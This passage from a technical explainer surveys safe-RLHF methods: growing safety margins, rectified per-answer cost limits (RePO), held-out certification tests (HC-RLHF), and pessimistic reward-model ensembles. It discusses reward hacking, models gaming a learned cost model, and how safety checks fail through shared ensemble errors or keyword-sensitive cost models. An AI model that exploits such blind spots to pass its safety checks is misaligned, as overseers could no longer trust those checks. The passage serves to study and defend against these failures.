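x = [ σ √( 2(1 + σ²) ln n − m² ) − m ] / (1 + σ²).

When ln n is large compared with m², the m² under the root hardly matters, and

x ≈ √( 2 ln(n) σ²/(1 + σ²) ) − m/(1 + σ²).

The first term is the growth in harm without a margin. The second is the reduction from the margin, which is fixed at m/(1 + σ²), or 0.8m for a sensor with σ = 0.5. The first term keeps growing with n, so it eventually exceeds the reduction from any fixed margin.

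The margin also has to grow to hold the harm at 0. Setting x = 0 in the exact formula gives m = σ√(2 ln n), which is roughly the largest underestimate among n options. Like the earlier approximation, this value is too high at realistic search sizes, so the table gives medians from numerical integration for σ = 0.5.

| Options searched | Median harm, no margin | Median harm, margin of 1 | Margin that keeps median harm at 0 | Options admitted with that margin |
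|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | −0.29 | 0.70 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 1.35 | 0.48 | 1.51 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.86 | 1.01 | 2.08 | 3% |

A margin of 1 is more than enough for a search of 100 options but too small for one of 10,000. The last column shows that larger margins leave fewer options available. The budget admits half of all options without a margin, but only 3% with a margin large enough for a search of a million, and most of the options that margin excludes are safe.

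Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a bound with the same growth for reward scores. When a system picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the score exceeds the answer's true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from a constant offset, where v measures the spread of the evaluator's errors. The same reasoning yields a margin that works for a cost under any reward. The chance that at least one of n normally distributed errors is below −m is at most

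n exp( −m²/(2σ²) ).

For a million options and σ = 0.5, a margin of 2.9 keeps this chance below 5%. It is larger than the table's 2.08, which only puts the median at 0, because it protects against every option in the search with 95% confidence.

Both calculations assume normal errors. Heavy-tailed errors require the margin to grow much faster, and no margin removes dead spots. The operator has to know how large the errors are among the options the agent picks, since Thind and colleagues found that a margin calibrated on random designs barely reduced violations. Instead of widening the margin, designers can restrict the search, as cPes does by limiting how strongly it favours the top rewards.

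### Limits on the average and limits on each case

A limit on average cost lets an agent offset harmful behaviour with behaviour that is safer than it needs to be. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation. In their example, a language model gives two answers with measured costs of −10 and 5, where anything above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second answer is unsafe.

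Their remedy is to count only the part of each cost that exceeds the limit, max(C, 0). The two answers then cost 0 and 5, an average of 2.5, and the average can be zero only if every answer is within the limit. Rectified policy optimization (RePO) trains the model to maximise the average of

R − λ max(C, 0),

where R is the helpfulness reward, together with the usual penalty on distance from the original model. In each training batch, the algorithm separates the answers that the cost model accepts from those it rejects. It trains on accepted answers for helpfulness alone, and on rejected ones for helpfulness minus λ times the cost. The weight λ rises with the average violation and never falls, up to a fixed cap.

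To isolate the problem, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe according to the cost model. Further training with a limit on the average cost did not make the answers safer, but training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe ones.

They also compared RePO with Safe RLHF, starting both from Alpaca-7B. The Safe RLHF version had an average measured cost of −12.5, far below the limit of 0, yet the cost model rated 9.4% of its answers unsafe. The RePO version's average was only slightly lower, at −13.9, but 3.9% of its answers were rated unsafe. On a smaller model, Llama 3.2-3B, the unsafe share was 23.3% with Safe RLHF and 8.5% with RePO.

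Those shares come from the cost model that RePO trained against, so gaming that model could also have produced the improvement. GPT-4, which played no part in the training, rated 72.0% of answers from the RePO version of Alpaca-7B safe, compared with 51.2% for Safe RLHF, and found a similar gain for the smaller model. Gaming therefore probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. GPT-4 rated answers to mostly different prompts, so the gap between its 72% and the cost model's 96% doesn't measure the cost model's error.

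The outcome depends on whether the max is applied before or after averaging the costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also uses a rectified penalty, but applies it to the average cost. The two answers with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, so the penalty is zero. The paper acknowledges that its method enforces safety only on average, and argues that a limit on every answer would make the optimization brittle.

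For the delivery robot, a limit on each route would rule out the fairground but not the back lane, where the sensor logs only one near miss. Similarly, RePO does not penalize a harmful answer that the cost model scores at −1. It also trains accepted answers only for helpfulness, so it does not push them well below the limit, and a small underestimate of cost can wrongly admit an answer close to the limit. A limit on each case therefore still needs a margin.

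### Fresh data

An agent can satisfy a constraint by luck on its training data and then violate it on new data. This is a form of regressional Goodhart, in which training selects for the accidents of a particular sample. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) reduces the problem by splitting the data between the two players in a Lagrangian game. One player adjusts the model on a training set, and the other sets the constraint weights, which act like Lagrange multipliers, on a separate validation set.

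Unlike a large neural network, which can memorise its training set, a handful of multipliers can memorise very little. For versions of their method, Cotter and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the violation on the validation set and the true violation. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the model. With n validation examples and m constraints, it scales roughly as √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic terms.

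They tested a simpler algorithm, which the proof doesn't cover, on four classification tasks. Most of the limits were fairness requirements, such as similar error rates across groups. The comparison method used all the data for both players. The table gives the largest violation on new data, in percentage points, averaged over 100 runs.

| Task | Violation, shared data | Violation, separate data | Error rate, shared data | Error rate, separate data |
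|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-crime communities | 2.2 | −0.8 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Matching business listings | 7.3 | 7.2 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Income above $50,000 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Reoffending | 3.8 | 0.4 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Separate data helped in three of the four tasks, but it also increased classification errors because the model had only half the data to learn from. It made almost no difference in the business task, where the model had already violated the limits during training, so overfitting was only part of the problem.

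Fresh data can also decide whether to release a model at all. Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as part of what they call the Seldonian framework. The algorithm trains a candidate on one part of the data and tests it once on the rest. It returns the candidate only if

average cost + t × s/√n ≤ limit,

where n is the number of test cases, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on the acceptable chance of a mistake. For a 10% chance and a large n, t is about 1.28. If the candidate fails, the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

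*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies this test to the Safe RLHF set-up and calls the method HC-RLHF. During training, HC-RLHF also adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost, so that the candidate is likely to pass. The researchers ran 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an allowed failure rate of 10%. All 30 candidates passed the test and were within the limit on a larger held-out dataset. If the true failure rate had been 10%, the chance of 30 successes in 30 trials would have been only 4%.

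In a second experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 72,000 prompts, kept 4,000 for the test and tried five limits. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but exceeded those of −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. They tried each limit only once, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the 30 trials.

HC-RLHF's safety test checks the average cost that the cost model assigns, which can differ from the true harm. Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 5. With 4,000 test prompts, a candidate passes if its average cost is just 0.1 below the limit. If the cost model underestimates harm by 1 on average, it does so on the test prompts too, and the test can't detect the error. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Safe RLHF's cost model is overly sensitive to keywords, so it can pass harmful answers that avoid them. Cotter and colleagues instead used validation data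 with recorded outcomes, such as whether a person reoffended. Correcting a cost model's errors requires new labels, because new prompts only correct for luck in sampling.

The certificate also covers only prompts like those in the test. The HC-RLHF paper warns that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection, and that harmful prompts may become more common after release. Because the limit applies to an average, a model can pass even if some of its answers are very harmful.

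Reusing the test weakens it further. A model exactly at the limit has a 10% chance of passing. If developers tried 20 such models and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 88%. Models tested on the same prompts tend to pass or fail together, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 10%.

Lam and Qian set the margin according to the number of candidate solutions. Their method produces a short list of solutions, from lenient to cautious, then uses a second dataset to pick the best one that passes. For independent candidates, the required margin grows from 1.28 standard errors for one candidate to 2.56 for 20 and 3.71 for 1,000. The method estimates the correlations between candidates, so similar solutions need a smaller margin. The resulting margin is usually much smaller than one that covers every possible solution at once.

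The correction works only if the developers finalize the list before they look at the test results. If they study the failed answers and retrain the model to avoid them, the test set has become training data and they need a new test set.

### Pessimistic estimates

A margin lowers the budget equally for every option, while a pessimistic estimate raises the estimated cost most where it is least certain. For example, the delivery robot's operator could add half a near miss to the count for a street the robot has used a thousand times, and three for a street it has never used. This targets extremal errors and sacrifices less reward than a margin of three on every street.

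Designers often train several cost models and compare their predictions to find where a learned cost is uncertain. They can then use the highest prediction or, as CAL does with its critics, add a multiple of the disagreement to the average. CAP does something similar for an agent's model of where its actions lead.

The best experimental support comes from experiments on rewards. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a larger gold model as the true reward and compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Using the lowest reward score corresponds to using the highest predicted cost.

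When a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers and the system returned the highest-scoring one, neither pessimistic method over-optimised, even with 25% of the training labels flipped. The plain average did over-optimise with the flipped labels. In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced over-optimisation but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A KL penalty alone had to be 20 times as large to remove it, and it noticeably reduced the final quality.

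These methods depend on the models making different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab show what happens when they don't. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² [ 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ],

while their expected disagreement, measured as a variance, is

σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

With five models and σ = 0.5, raising the correlation between their errors from 0.2 to 0.6 increases the error variance of their average from 0.09 to 0.17 and cuts the expected variance among their estimates from 0.16 to 0.08. The average becomes less reliable, while the disagreement that should reveal this shrinks. For example, five copies of the delivery robot's front sensor would all classify the back lane as safe.

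Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. The scores would look the same if the difference were real, so detecting the error takes an outside measurement. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found this limit in practice, where ensembles failed to prevent several reward hacks. It explains that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model don't capture the uncertainty that comes from pretraining.

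Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. Hossain and colleagues calculate that ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. On safety comparisons from the Safe RLHF project's data, the same ten were equivalent to 2.9. Variety helped more than the number of judges did, since adding five weaker open models to six of the strongest commercial ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 on general comparisons.

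Pessimism can make an agent less useful. Coste and colleagues note that relying on the lowest reward can reduce performance because it is so conservative. The simulated robot that learned exaggerated costs with RLSF gave up most of its reward. A pessimistic agent also avoids unfamiliar places, so it never collects the data that would show which are safe.

A more cautious constraint doesn't always visibly reduce helpfulness. HC-RLHF used a more cautious constraint than Safe RLHF, yet on 100 test prompts GPT-4 rated its model's answers more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. GPT-4 also preferred HC-RLHF on harmlessness, by 46% to 29%. However, HC-RLHF's constraint is cautious in an unusual way. It penalises variation in cost between answers, which discourages the model from offsetting unsafe answers with very safe ones, but it doesn't measure how uncertain the cost model is about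 any particular answer.

| Feature | Effect it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cost measures what the reward sensor misses | Exploits that raise the reward unnoticed | Harms that the designer didn't anticipate |
| Cost errors unrelated to the reward | Search that favours underestimated options | Rewards that favour harm itself |
| Margin that grows with the search | Ordinary underestimates near the budget | Dead spots, heavy-tailed errors and the loss of many safe options |
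| Limit on each case | Very safe behaviour that pays for unsafe behaviour | Harm that the cost underestimates, especially close to the limit |
| Fresh data for multipliers and tests | Limits met by luck on the training sample | Cost-model errors that recur on new data, changed conditions and reuse of the test |
| Pessimistic cost estimates | Underestimates in unfamiliar cases | Errors that all the models share, and lost reward |
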